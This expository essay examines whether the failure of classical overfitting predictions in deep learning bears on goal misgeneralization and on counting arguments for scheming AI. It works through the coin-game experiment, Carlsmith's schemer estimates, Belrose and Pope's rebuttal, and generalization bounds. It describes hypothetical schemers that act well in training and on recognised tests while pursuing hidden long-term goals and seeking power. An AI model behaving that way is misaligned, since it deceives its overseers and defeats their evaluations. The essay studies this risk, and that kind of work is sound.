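# Does the failure of overfitting predictions tell us anything about which goals AI systems learn? Test error and behavior under distribution shift

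## Two meanings of generalization

In machine learning, generalization is the ability of a trained system to do well on cases that were not among its training examples. The word covers both success on new cases from the same source as those examples and success on cases from a different source. Standard learning theory mostly concerns new cases from the same source. Many worries about advanced AI are instead about what a system will do, and what it will aim at, in situations unlike those in its training.

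Classical reasoning suggested that very large neural networks would memorize their training data and do badly on new data. Some writers now cite the failure of this well-known prediction as evidence against a similar-sounding one, that training will produce AI systems with goals their designers did not intend. A simple video game can illustrate most of the terms needed to judge this comparison.

### Training, and a game with a coin

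A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It turns an input (an image, a stretch of text, a frame of a video game) into an output (a label, the next word, a button press). Training sets the parameters. In supervised learning, engineers supply inputs together with the correct outputs. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, and an algorithm, usually some form of stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In reinforcement learning, the network acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward instead of correct outputs, and the algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more likely. Researchers call such a network an agent and its rule for choosing actions a policy.

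Developers of frontier models use both methods. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) lists the usual stages: pre-training on large amounts of unlabeled data, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Each stage has its own source of cases, so such a model trains on several sources in sequence.

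In an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), an agent plays a game in which it starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. Reaching the coin gives 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else gives points. A program generates endless different layouts, but in every training level it puts the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

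### What a held-out test measures

The training distribution specifies how likely each possible case is to appear as a training example. In the game, the level generator sets these probabilities. It produces some layouts often and others rarely, and a level with the coin on the left has probability zero.

Learning theory usually assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Independent" means that one example does not influence which example comes next. "Identically distributed" means that every example, during training and afterwards, comes from the same source with the same probabilities. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) describes independence as a strong assumption, since people who have seen one case often change their behavior, which changes later cases. The assumption is still reasonable for the many phenomena that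 human behavior barely affects in the short run.

The assumption makes estimation possible. If future cases come from the same source as past ones, then an average over a random sample approximates the average over everything the source will produce, much as a poll of randomly chosen voters approximates the electorate. Engineers exploit this with a held-out test set: they shuffle the data, set part of it aside, train on the rest, and score the finished network on the part it never saw. In symbols, if $P$ is the training distribution and $f$ the learned rule, the quantity of interest is the expected loss

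$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,\text{loss}(f(x),y)\,],$$

and the average loss on the held-out cases estimates it. The estimate gets good quickly. With 10,000 held-out cases, a measured accuracy of 90 percent will usually lie within about 0.6 percentage points of the true figure.

A network overfits when it fits its training examples well and does much worse on new examples from the same distribution. An overfitted agent in the coin game might have stored a string of button presses for each training level. It would collect every coin in training but fall into the first pit of a new level. In-distribution generalization means doing well on new examples from the training distribution, which is what a held-out test measures.

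Training data alone never determine which rule a network learns, because for any finite set of levels, countless policies collect every coin but behave differently outside those levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two settings of the parameters that both perform well in training but behave differently at test time. Which one training produces depends partly on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values, and partly on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. The network's architecture is one source of inductive bias.

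Simplicity bias is an inductive bias toward solutions that are simple in some stated sense. The sense has to be stated because a rule that is short in one language can be long in another. For example, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a rule's simplicity by its description length, the number of bits needed to write it in a fixed code.

### Moving the coin

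Now suppose someone changes the level generator so that the coin can lie anywhere. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it later meets. Out-of-distribution generalization means doing well on cases from a different source than the training examples. If $Q$ is the new source, the relevant quantity is $R_Q(f)$, but the old held-out test still estimates $R_P(f)$.

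An agent could have learned either of two rules, "get the coin" or "go right." Both earn the same reward on every training level, because an agent that reaches the far right runs into the coin. They also earn the same reward on every held-out level, because the same generator made those levels, so testing on more of them would not separate the two rules. An agent that goes right has not overfitted, because it copes with pits and enemies it has never met before. The rules earn different rewards only on a level where the coin is somewhere else.

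| What the agent learned | Training levels | New levels, coin at far right | New levels, coin moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored button presses for each training level | Gets the coin | Usually fails | Usually fails |
| "Go right" | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | Misses the coin unless it lies in the way |
| "Get the coin" | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) sorts decision rules into nested sets in the same way. Many rules work on the training data, fewer also work on an i.i.d. test set, and fewer still keep working when the data change systematically. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in training but stops doing so under some distribution shift. In the game, the far right of the level is a shortcut for locating the coin.

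A training level with the coin in the middle would have been a disambiguating example, meaning a training case in which two rules that otherwise agree give different answers. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea, the "distinguishing" level, on which some policy that is optimal for the unintended goal is suboptimal for the true one. It describes a distribution shift by the share of distinguishing levels in training and in deployment. Its main concern is the case where that share is near zero in training and near one in deployment.

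The problem can arise even if the training distribution includes some levels with the coin out of place. Suppose one level in 10,000 is like this. A training set of 1,000 levels then has just under a 10 percent chance of containing any. An agent that always goes right loses at most a thousandth of a point per level on average across the distribution, out of a possible 10, which is far too little for an ordinary test score to reveal.

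Deployment is the use of a system after training, on whatever cases its users bring to it. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) draw a sharp line between training and deployment, but they acknowledge that this is a simplification because a system can also keep learning while in use. A held-out score predicts performance in deployment only to the extent that deployment resembles the source of the test cases.

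### What counts as a goal

The intended goal is what the designers wanted the system to pursue, and a proxy goal is a different aim that earned the same reward in training. The training levels alone can't show whether the coin or the right-hand wall is the goal, because no level favored one over the other. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, offers a way to distinguish them. His "specified goal" is, roughly, the one whose pursuit the reward process would keep rewarding across a very wide variety of hypothetical situations. The game's code rewards touching the coin wherever it lies and would not reward touching a bare wall, so the coin is the specified goal.

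Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent outside its training distribution competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. An agent that clears every obstacle but runs past the coin fits this definition, because its abilities have carried over but it is not pursuing the coin. If the designers redrew the game's graphics and the agent started bumping into walls, its abilities would have failed to carry over, and there would be no reason to speak of a wrong goal. Reward errors are a separate problem. In the coin game, the reward is correct on every level, even when the coin has been moved.

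Researchers mean at least two things by "goal." In the behavioral sense, a goal is a pattern in what a system does, as when people say that a thermostat is trying to keep a room warm. Shah and colleagues count a system's behavior as consistent with a goal if one can view that behavior as performing the corresponding task well, and they require no inner representation or desire. Several goals can fit the same behavior by this standard, so the coin agent has both of its candidate goals on the training levels. Brown and Young measure goals in this sense by putting a trained agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each pair, and recording how often it reaches each object first. They treat those frequencies as the agent's preferences.

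In the other sense, a goal is something represented inside the system that helps to produce its behavior. Ngo and colleagues say a policy has "internally-represented goals" if it favors certain outcomes and regularly chooses what to do by forecasting which actions would bring those outcomes about. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with separate learned components for estimating the current state of its environment, predicting the effects of an action, and predicting reward. PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts the outcome of each, and favors those with the highest predicted reward. If a coin agent were built this way, one could check directly whether the output of its reward predictor rises near coins or near right-hand walls.

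Most networks have no such labeled part, and looking inside them is harder. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a language model as it wrote short programs in several steps. They found a sparse set of 122 attention heads (internal components) whose output encoded the next step before the model began to write it. Descriptions read from these heads three tokens (word fragments) before a step began matched that step at least 90 percent of the time, as judged by a second language model that gave credit for partial matches. When the researchers copied the encoding into a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same step there, in different code. This is fairly direct evidence of an inner state that guides action. However, the prompt had spelled out the steps, and each lasted only a few lines of code, so they are quite different from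 a lasting goal instilled by training.

Neither sense has an agreed test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen et al., 2026) points out that an agent may miss a goal through lack of ability, and that a system with an unintended inner goal may behave well while good behavior is useful to it. The paper therefore combines behavioral tests with probes of the network's internal states. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that no objective measure of goal-directedness exists. One difficulty it raises is how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and the paper sees the same difficulty for methods that examine internal states. The coin agent's goal is just as hard to identify, because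 "finish the level" fits its training record as well as "get the coin" does.

For the coin agent, the choice of sense changes little, because under either sense one can move the coin and see what the agent does. The choice matters more for a schemer, a model that performs well in training as a means to a longer-term goal of its own. A schemer would behave well on any test it recognized as a test, so its good behavior there would be weak evidence about its goal. Carlsmith defines schemers more narrowly, requiring that the model seek power for itself or other AIs. He assumes for his analysis that the systems in question make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives, and says this assumption is not innocent.

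The case for expecting schemers often rests on a counting argument, an inference from "more of the possible outcomes have property X" to "the outcome will probably have property X". The old expectation that large networks would overfit can take the same form. The overfitting precedent is the use of that expectation's failure as a reason to doubt counting arguments about goals. Theorists had failed to foresee that networks would do well on held-out tests, which in the game are new levels with the coin still at the far right. Does that success tell us anything about what networks will aim at in new kinds of situations?

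## The argument from overfitting and the reply to it

Estimates of how likely training is to produce a schemer differ widely. Carlsmith puts the chance at about 25 percent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than a human, understands its own situation, and was trained with pre-training and then reinforcement learning from human feedback on long, varied, real-world tasks. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their February 2024 essay, *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, sets out the overfitting precedent at length to argue against a counting argument that Carlsmith had described three months earlier.

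### Counting possible schemers

Carlsmith starts from the models that would earn high reward in training and sorts them by their goals. In his example, a model earns reward for collecting gold coins within an episode, which is roughly the period whose results count toward the reward. Its goal might be gold coins in the episode for their own sake, something that almost always comes with them, or the reward itself. Each of these goals is fairly specific.

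A schemer's goal can be nearly anything that reaches beyond the episode. A model that wanted to prove theorems forever and a model that wanted to cover the Moon in solar panels could both collect coins now because good performance would stop training from changing their goals and leave them better placed to gain power later. This assumes that performing well in training is a good route to power, which Carlsmith regards as uncertain. If it is, more of the possible high-reward models are schemers than non-schemers. The "strict counting argument" is that training will therefore probably select a schemer, other things equal.

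Carlsmith does not rest his own view on that step, because he is unsure how to make sense of it. The step would follow if training were equally likely to select any individual model that earns high reward. But schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that might lead training to favor one whole class over the other. He compares this to guessing where a man called Bob had dinner. Suppose Bob's neighborhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and nobody knows which cuisine he prefers. If he prefers Mexican food, he can go to a Mexican restaurant, so the ratio is rather weak evidence of where he went. The ratio still matters a little, because more restaurants also means more variety in quality.

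A related mistake is to forget that selection by training can quickly outweigh a lopsided count of possible goals. Factories build working cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car. Carlsmith supposes, for illustration, that there are $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) schemer-like goals for every other goal. If one step of gradient descent can halve the set of candidates, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome those odds, and a very large training run may involve more than a million steps.

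The version Carlsmith finds persuasive is the "hazy counting argument." According to this argument, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still earn high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. The number of ways matters only because it makes the possibility worth taking seriously. He would not give the same weight to a model that performs well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since that depends on one peculiar goal. Carlsmith calls the hazy argument unprincipled and informal, and he worries that he finds it persuasive partly because the people around him already take scheming seriously.

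### The parody

Belrose and Pope respond with an argument of the same form whose conclusion is false.

| Step | Counting argument for schemers | Parody |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to earn high reward. | Networks that generalize must compute fairly specific functions. |
| 2 | Schemers can have a very wide range of goals and still earn high reward. | Networks that overfit can do almost anything on new inputs. |
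| 3 | So there are "more" high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers. | So there are "more" networks that overfit than networks that generalize. |
| 4 | So, other things equal, training should produce a schemer. | So, other things equal, training should produce a network that overfits. |

Large networks usually generalize, so the argument in the right-hand column must contain an error. Belrose and Pope accept its first three steps and think the error is the inference from step 3 to step 4, which also appears in the left-hand column. They consider the parody's premises stronger than the left-hand argument's, because one can count the functions that fit a set of examples, whereas the claim that schemers earn high reward depends on scheming being a good strategy.

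People did reason in the way the parody describes. Belrose and Pope cite a popular 2006 textbook, *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, which fits curves to a handful of points. Infinitely many polynomials of high enough degree pass through every point, but almost all of them predict any further point very badly. Belrose and Pope also construct a vague version of the argument, which says that there seem to be many ways for a model to overfit while performing well in training, so we should give substantial weight to the possibility that it will overfit. They write that many machine learning researchers found this argument appealing, and that a great deal of evidence has since counted against it.

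### Counting ways to add

For a worked example, they turn to an experiment in which Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, trained small networks to add two four-digit numbers. Each number runs from 0 to 9,999, so there are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible problems. The sums run from 0 to 19,998, which makes 19,999 possible answers. A function here is any complete table with one answer, right or wrong, for every problem. The number of such tables is

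$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.10 \times 10^{430{,}100{,}828}.$$

Fitting a training set of 992 problems fixes 992 entries in the table and leaves all the others free, so the number of tables that fit perfectly is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000-992} \approx 2.75 \times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}.$$

The number of possible tables has 430 million digits, and ruling out those that don't fit the training data shortens it by about 4,267 digits. A table picked at random from those that remain has a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting a given new problem right. The share of these tables that get more than half of the new problems right was too small to calculate with the software Belrose and Pope tried, but a standard bound from probability theory puts it below one in $10^{184{,}000{,}000}$. If training picked evenly among these tables, we would never see a network learn to add.

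In practice networks do learn it. Caballero and colleagues tried training sets of 144 to 1,008 problems, averaging over more than 1,000 runs at each size, and found that test performance began to improve much more steeply at around 415 training problems. They do not specify how they drew the test problems, but they call the task four-digit addition throughout, and the usual practice is to draw training and test problems from one pool. If they did so, the experiment measured only in-distribution generalization.

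The count includes far more functions than these networks could have learned. Each network had one transformer block of width 128 and roughly 200,000 parameters. Stored as 32-bit numbers, those parameters allow fewer than $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ different settings, so the networks could represent almost none of the $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ tables. Networks may therefore generalize because they cannot represent the bad functions.

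Belrose and Pope anticipate this explanation and reject it, citing work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues. Goldstein's group added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 percent on a test where guessing scores 50, while an ordinary network scored 98.5 percent. The experiment shows that ordinary training avoided bad solutions that lay close to the good one, but it doesn't measure what share of all parameter settings is bad.

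### What equal weighting assumes

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake in both columns to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possible outcome equal probability without a reason to favor some. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A standard illustration, which they cite, is Bertrand's paradox. If a chord is drawn at random across a circle, the probability that it is longer than a side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on what "at random" means. It is 1/3 if one picks two points on the circumference, 1/2 if one picks the chord's midpoint along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the midpoint from anywhere inside the circle. Goals raise the same problem, because "wants gold coins" could count as one goal or as thousands, depending on how finely one distinguishes coins, places and times.

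The philosopher Michael Huemer would give equal weight only to variables that explain the others. That might justify counting goals if a goal were a separate component that drove everything else a system did. Belrose and Pope reject this picture because they see a goal as a convenient summary of behavior, which means the behavior explains the goal. Carlsmith is not persuaded, since goals that people represent explicitly do seem to explain what they do. For example, someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there. Belrose and Pope are using the behavioral sense of "goal" and Carlsmith the internal one.

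Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who drew on a draft of the essay, made a related case in a memo published in March 2024. He thinks counting arguments provide roughly zero evidence that pre-training plus reinforcement learning from human feedback will eventually yield schemers. In his view, people have mistakenly been counting functions. Many different settings of a network's parameters can compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. A repaired argument would have to estimate what share of the settings leads to scheming, which Turner considers much harder than counting functions. Evan Hubinger, who had made counting arguments of his own, agreed that one should not count functions but said he had been counting programs or parameter settings all along.

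Turner's claim excludes systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents, although Carlsmith's estimate concerns models trained on long real-world tasks. Turner has stopped giving weight to arguments he now thinks unsound, but he says he is not offering a positive argument that alignment is easy, and he still favors testing models for scheming. He links the two columns because he sees the alignment of an AI system as a question of generalization too.

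### The reply

The reply is that this link treats two meanings of generalization as one. Stated as an argument, it has four steps.

1. Theorists expected large networks to do badly on new examples from the training distribution.
2. The failure of that prediction shows that training usually avoids functions that fit the training examples but do badly on the rest of that distribution.
3. A network with a proxy goal can do well on the entire training distribution, and so can a schemer. They differ from a network with the intended goal only on other cases.
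4. So the tendency described in step 2 need not lead training to avoid the networks described in step 3.

In symbols, $R_P(f)$ can be small while $R_Q(f)$ is large, as with the agent that goes right in the coin game.

Suppose a network answers all 100 million four-digit addition problems correctly, so that it cannot have overfitted. Now let the inputs have up to five digits. More than $10^{52{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ functions give the correct answer to every four-digit problem, so perfect performance on those problems rules out none of them, yet only one is also right on all the longer problems. But this number is no better as evidence that the network will fail on five digits than the earlier one was as evidence that it would fail on four. The reply therefore limits what anyone can conclude from the counting argument's failure, but doesn't restore the argument.

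Step 4 is worded "need not" because success on one distribution can still be evidence about another. An inductive bias belongs to the training method and affects how a network treats every input, including inputs unlike any in training. If a network gets four-digit sums right because it has learned to carry digits, it may well handle five-digit sums too. The strength of the evidence depends on why the network succeeded. When the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pressed the distinction between test error and behavior under distribution shift in the discussion of the essay, Belrose answered that the shift from training to deployment is quite mild and that developers regularly retrain their models on new data from use.

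The researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out another difference between the two columns in a later comment on the essay. Anyone who worries about schemers already assumes a model capable of long-term planning and deception. Such a model could serve nearly any goal by giving the right answers for the time being, so its training record is compatible with nearly all of them. A network that learns addition can't do this, and neither can the coin agent. Byrnes agreed that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom if one assumes this sort of scheming is impossible. On that view, experiments with simple agents can test whether training settles on proxy goals, but they provide little evidence about how a highly capable model would behave.

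### Carlsmith's answer

Carlsmith replied in the same discussion. He describes a highly capable model that has just been trained on long and varied tasks. The model understands the world and its own training, and it earns high reward because it is pursuing some goal. An observer has to guess which goal, and the hazy argument is for an observer who has no specific theory of what training favors. This observer knows that very many goals would lead to scheming, that the other goals that earn high reward are much more specific, and that there is no strong reason to think training favors those more specific goals. Carlsmith thinks this observer should be worried.

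Carlsmith considers two objections that Belrose and Pope might be making. One is that the same reasoning would have led people to wrongly expect overfitting, so the reasoning must be unreliable. Carlsmith agrees that it would have led people to give overfitting a substantial probability, but argues that this would not have been a mistake, because uncertain people often give sizable probabilities to things that turn out to be false.

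Bob now lives in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we know only that he ate at a restaurant on Saturday. Carlsmith thinks the probability that he ate Chinese food should be "hefty." Equal weighting would make it 91 percent, but Carlsmith does not commit to a figure. We then learn that in the previous week Bob chose among a thousand movie theaters, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and went golfing because he likes golf. Counting the options would have led us to predict a movie, but Carlsmith doubts that this failure should change our guess about the restaurant very much. He also asks what his critics would use instead of counting. If one of a town's thousand residents is a murderer, it seems natural to spread suspicion widely rather than suspect one person. Critics who reject counting goals should explain why such similar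 reasoning is reasonable in that case.

The restaurant analogy is fair as a point about one surprise, but it understates the evidence against counting arguments from deep learning. Bob's taste for golf is almost no evidence about his taste in food, whereas a single training process determines both how a network handles new levels of a game and what it pursues in them. Bob also went against a prediction based on counting only once, while networks have done so on a great many tasks. If he kept passing over the most common option in many kinds of choices, a sensible observer would stop relying on counts to predict him. How far that reasoning extends to goals depends on how closely the choice of a goal resembles the choices already observed.

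The other possible objection, which Carlsmith finds more promising, is that the success of large networks is positive evidence about what training favors. It would be like having seen Bob pass many Chinese restaurants in a different city on his way to a Mexican one. But anyone making this objection has to name the property that training has turned out to favor, and show that non-schemers have it and schemers lack it.

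Carlsmith considers several candidates for X. One is "naturalness," but it is unclear whether schemers lack that. Another is behaving similarly in training and in testing. He sees no obvious way in which a schemer violates this standard, because it pursues the same goal in both and only its opportunity to act on that goal openly changes. The most familiar explanation of why networks do not overfit is that training favors simple functions, but schemers might do well on that criterion, since they can have almost any goal, including a very simple one. Carlsmith adds that a good account of X should also predict what happens in ordinary goal misgeneralization, where no one is scheming. This is a demanding requirement. In the coin game, for example, an agent that goes right applies one rule on every level, so a preference for consistent rules would not count against it.

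Belrose and Pope offer two real candidates for X. They note that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to switch its behavior sharply in response to subtle signs that it could get away with scheming. They also describe deep networks as collections of shallower ones, in which long chains of if-then reasoning would be hard to build. But neither candidate follows from the fact that large networks generalize, so each needs its own evidence. Neither would rule out the agent that goes right, either, since its rule is short and never switches.

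### Three uses of the precedent

The overfitting precedent can serve as a counterexample, a track record, or positive evidence about goals. The distinction between distributions matters to a different degree in each case.

Networks that learn to add are a counterexample to equal weighting. They show that training does not give equal weight to all the functions that fit the training data, so no one can assume as a general rule that the more numerous kind of outcome is more probable. The reply does not affect this point, because a counterexample to a general rule can come from any distribution. But the counterexample refutes only the strict counting argument, which Carlsmith already doubted, and it concerns equal weighting of functions, not of goals. Training could be strongly biased toward policies that clear pits and still have almost no bias between policies that go right and policies that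 get the coin.

The failure of the overfitting prediction is a reason to trust a priori arguments about deep learning less. Plausible reasoning about what training would produce turned out to be badly wrong, and the argument for schemers resembles that reasoning. The reply weakens this reason for distrust but doesn't remove it, because a failed prediction is weaker evidence about a new one the more the two differ. Engineers also helped make the earlier prediction fail, since they have long compared training methods by their scores on held-out tests and kept the ones that did well. Caballero and colleagues, for example, used weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that is a common defense against overfitting. A held-out test gives engineers no comparable way to select for the intended goal. Distrust of a priori reasoning also applies equally to the claim that networks built from shallow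 parts would find it hard to scheme.

To count as positive evidence, the precedent has to show that training tends to produce the intended goals. Belrose and Pope make a similar claim when they write that deep learning has a strong bias toward networks that generalize "the way humans want," since otherwise it would not be economically useful. They need something like this claim to put the probability of scheming as low as 0.1 percent, because rejecting a bad argument for scheming does not by itself make it improbable. Carlsmith points out that his report also contains two arguments they do not address, both about the path training takes from one model to the next. The reply applies in full to Belrose and Pope's positive claim, because a network could do well on the training distribution with the intended goal, a proxy goal or a schemer's goal. The claim could still be true if whatever steers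 networks away from memorizing also steers them toward the intended goal, or if deployed systems rarely meet cases where these goals would lead to different behavior.

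## What learning theory guarantees on and off the training distribution

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when performance on a sample carries over to new cases. None of its theorems implied that large networks would overfit. People added that prediction themselves, so the networks' success doesn't refute the theory, though many accounts treat it as if it did. It is easy to add a prediction in the same way when reasoning about goals.

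### What the classical bound implied

The simplest theorem concerns a finite list $H$ of candidate rules that someone fixes before seeing any data. Each rule has a true error rate on the training distribution and a measured error rate on $m$ examples drawn independently from it. For a single rule, the chance that the two rates differ by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. But training picks its rule after seeing the examples, so a useful guarantee has to cover every rule on the list at once. The limit on the chance that at least one rule has a gap above $\epsilon$ is $|H|$ times as large. Setting that total equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule on the list has

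$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For a list of just two rules, "get the coin" and "go right," with 1,000 training levels and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 0.047, so each rule's measured error rate lies within five percentage points of its true one. In the four-digit addition example, the number of possible answer tables has a natural logarithm of about 990 million, and there are 992 training problems. The bound is then about 707, which is uninformative because error rates lie between 0 and 1, so no gap can exceed 1. Counting only the tables that the network could represent still gives a bound of about 47, since the network has 200,000 parameters of 32 bits each.

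Theorists call such a bound vacuous. It is no reason to expect failure, just as a forecast that tomorrow's temperature will stay below 700 degrees is no reason to expect heat. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) makes this point about the general theory. For infinite lists of rules, theorists replace $\ln|H|$ with a measure of capacity, which is roughly how flexibly a class of rules can fit arbitrary labels. Finite capacity is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that holds for every distribution. A class without that guarantee may still do well on the distributions that occur in practice.

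The prediction of overfitting therefore depended on a further claim, found in textbooks but not established by the theorems. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly." The 2006 textbook that Belrose and Pope cite for its badly behaved polynomials also presents a statistical criterion that favors polynomials of intermediate degree. Wilson attributes this preference to the prior (the weighting of candidates before any data come in), which treated the coefficients of low and high powers alike. If the penalty on each coefficient instead grows with its power, even a polynomial of degree 150 fits simple data with a simple curve.

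### Random labels, double descent and poisoned networks

In the best-known experiment on the subject, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels of training images with random ones. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, so guessing is right 10 percent of the time. Nothing connected a picture with its new label, and a network could fit the labels only by memorizing them. The networks managed this almost perfectly with unchanged training settings. These are the results, in percent, with weight decay and similar defenses against overfitting switched off:

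| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 9.78 | 85.75 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82 | 9.86 | 76.07 |
| Fully connected, three layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 10.48 | 52.39 |

Regularization raised Inception's test accuracy on true labels only to 89.05 percent, so it was not the main reason the network didn't overfit.

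The architecture, size and training algorithm were the same for true and random labels, so they alone can't explain why the gap is small when the labels are true. The experiment also counts against the idea that training can reach only a small set of rules. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if this were so, networks would have made many training errors on the random labels. Networks evidently find a pattern if the data contain one, and otherwise memorize. The training levels of the coin game contain two patterns, and the experiment doesn't indicate which one a network would find.

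A second surprise was double descent. As a model gets more parameters, its test error first falls, then rises until the model is just large enough to fit the training set perfectly, and then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues popularized the phenomenon in 2019, though Wilson traces it to work from 1989 and reproduces it in a simple linear model. He explains the second descent by the growing volume of "flat" solutions, those where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. Once many parameter settings fit the data perfectly, they all have the same loss, and training is more likely to land on the flat ones.

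Tom Goldstein's group poisoned networks by rewarding them for wrong answers on a separate set of examples. These networks fit their training data but do badly on new data, an outcome that ordinary training avoids. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019) reports a harder test of the method, using an ordinary and a poisoned copy of one network trained to read house numbers in street photographs. Both copies labeled every training image correctly, but the ordinary one scored 97.1 percent on the test images and the poisoned one 28.2 percent.

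Huang and colleagues explain the ordinary result by volume. Each solution sits in a region of parameter settings where the training loss stays low, and the region around the good solution is much larger. With so many dimensions, small differences in width produce enormous differences in volume. For a network with 269,722 parameters, the size of one they trained on CIFAR-10, a region 1 percent wider in every direction has more than $10^{1165}$ times the volume. The effect depends on the kind of model, however. A linear model with slightly more parameters also fitted the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, but it scored 49 percent on the test, against 92 percent for the network, as the textbook intuition would predict for the linear model.

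This bears on the dispute over what a counting argument should count. If we count functions, we should expect large networks to overfit, but if we count parameter settings by volume, we may well expect them not to. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until they found a setting with low training loss. The resulting networks generalized about as well as ones trained in the ordinary way, at least on small problems. So the failure of overfitting predictions doesn't refute Evan Hubinger's version of the counting argument, which concerns programs or parameter settings. That version still lacks the estimate that Turner says it would need.

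Volume is also an imperfect guide to which solutions generalize. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) confirmed that poisoned solutions usually occupy less volume on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then compared networks trained on smaller and larger sets of correctly labeled images. The networks trained on the larger set also fit the smaller one, and they did far better on the test. But measured by loss on the smaller set, they occupied much less volume than networks trained on that set alone, which may be why training on the smaller set never finds them. The pattern was less consistent on two simpler tasks.

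So a bias that steers training away from terrible solutions can also steer it away from excellent ones. Like those better networks, an agent that gets the coin might be compatible with every training level but hard for training to find. The poisoning experiments can't settle this, because the poison examples came from the training distribution, where both "get the coin" and "go right" are good solutions.

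### Bounds that allow for preferences

Wilson's larger claim is that understanding deep learning never required new theory. The tools he has in mind are PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") and a simpler relative that allows some rules more weight than others. Let $\pi(h)$ be the prior weight of rule $h$, fixed before anyone sees the data, and let all the weights sum to at most 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule satisfies

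$$R_P(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\pi(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}},$$

where $R_P(h)$ is the true error rate on the training distribution and $\hat{R}(h)$ the measured one. Equal weights of $1/|H|$ give back the classical bound, except that $2/\delta$ becomes $1/\delta$ because this version limits the gap in one direction only. The principle of indifference, which Belrose and Pope blame for bad counting arguments, is thus one choice of prior among many.

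For addition, the choice of prior strongly affects what the bound guarantees. With 992 training problems and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 between training and test error for any rule with a prior weight of at least one in 20 million, which corresponds to a description of about 24 bits. If all possible answer tables are weighted equally, each gets far less weight than that.

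For real networks, researchers use a prior that favors rules with short descriptions. They train the network, compress it, and use the compressed file's size to calculate the bound. Wilson reports that Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used such methods in 2022 to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a model with millions of parameters had an error rate of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with a trivial bound of 100 percent.

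Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that this explains as much as Wilson thinks. The bound is tight only if the networks that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, and whether they are depends on the learning problem. Lotfi's group appeals to the large amount of structure in real datasets, which is a substantive assumption about the world. The bound can still certify that a particular network has not overfitted. But a theorist who knew the inequality in 2006 would still have had to train and compress a large network to find out that the bound was small.

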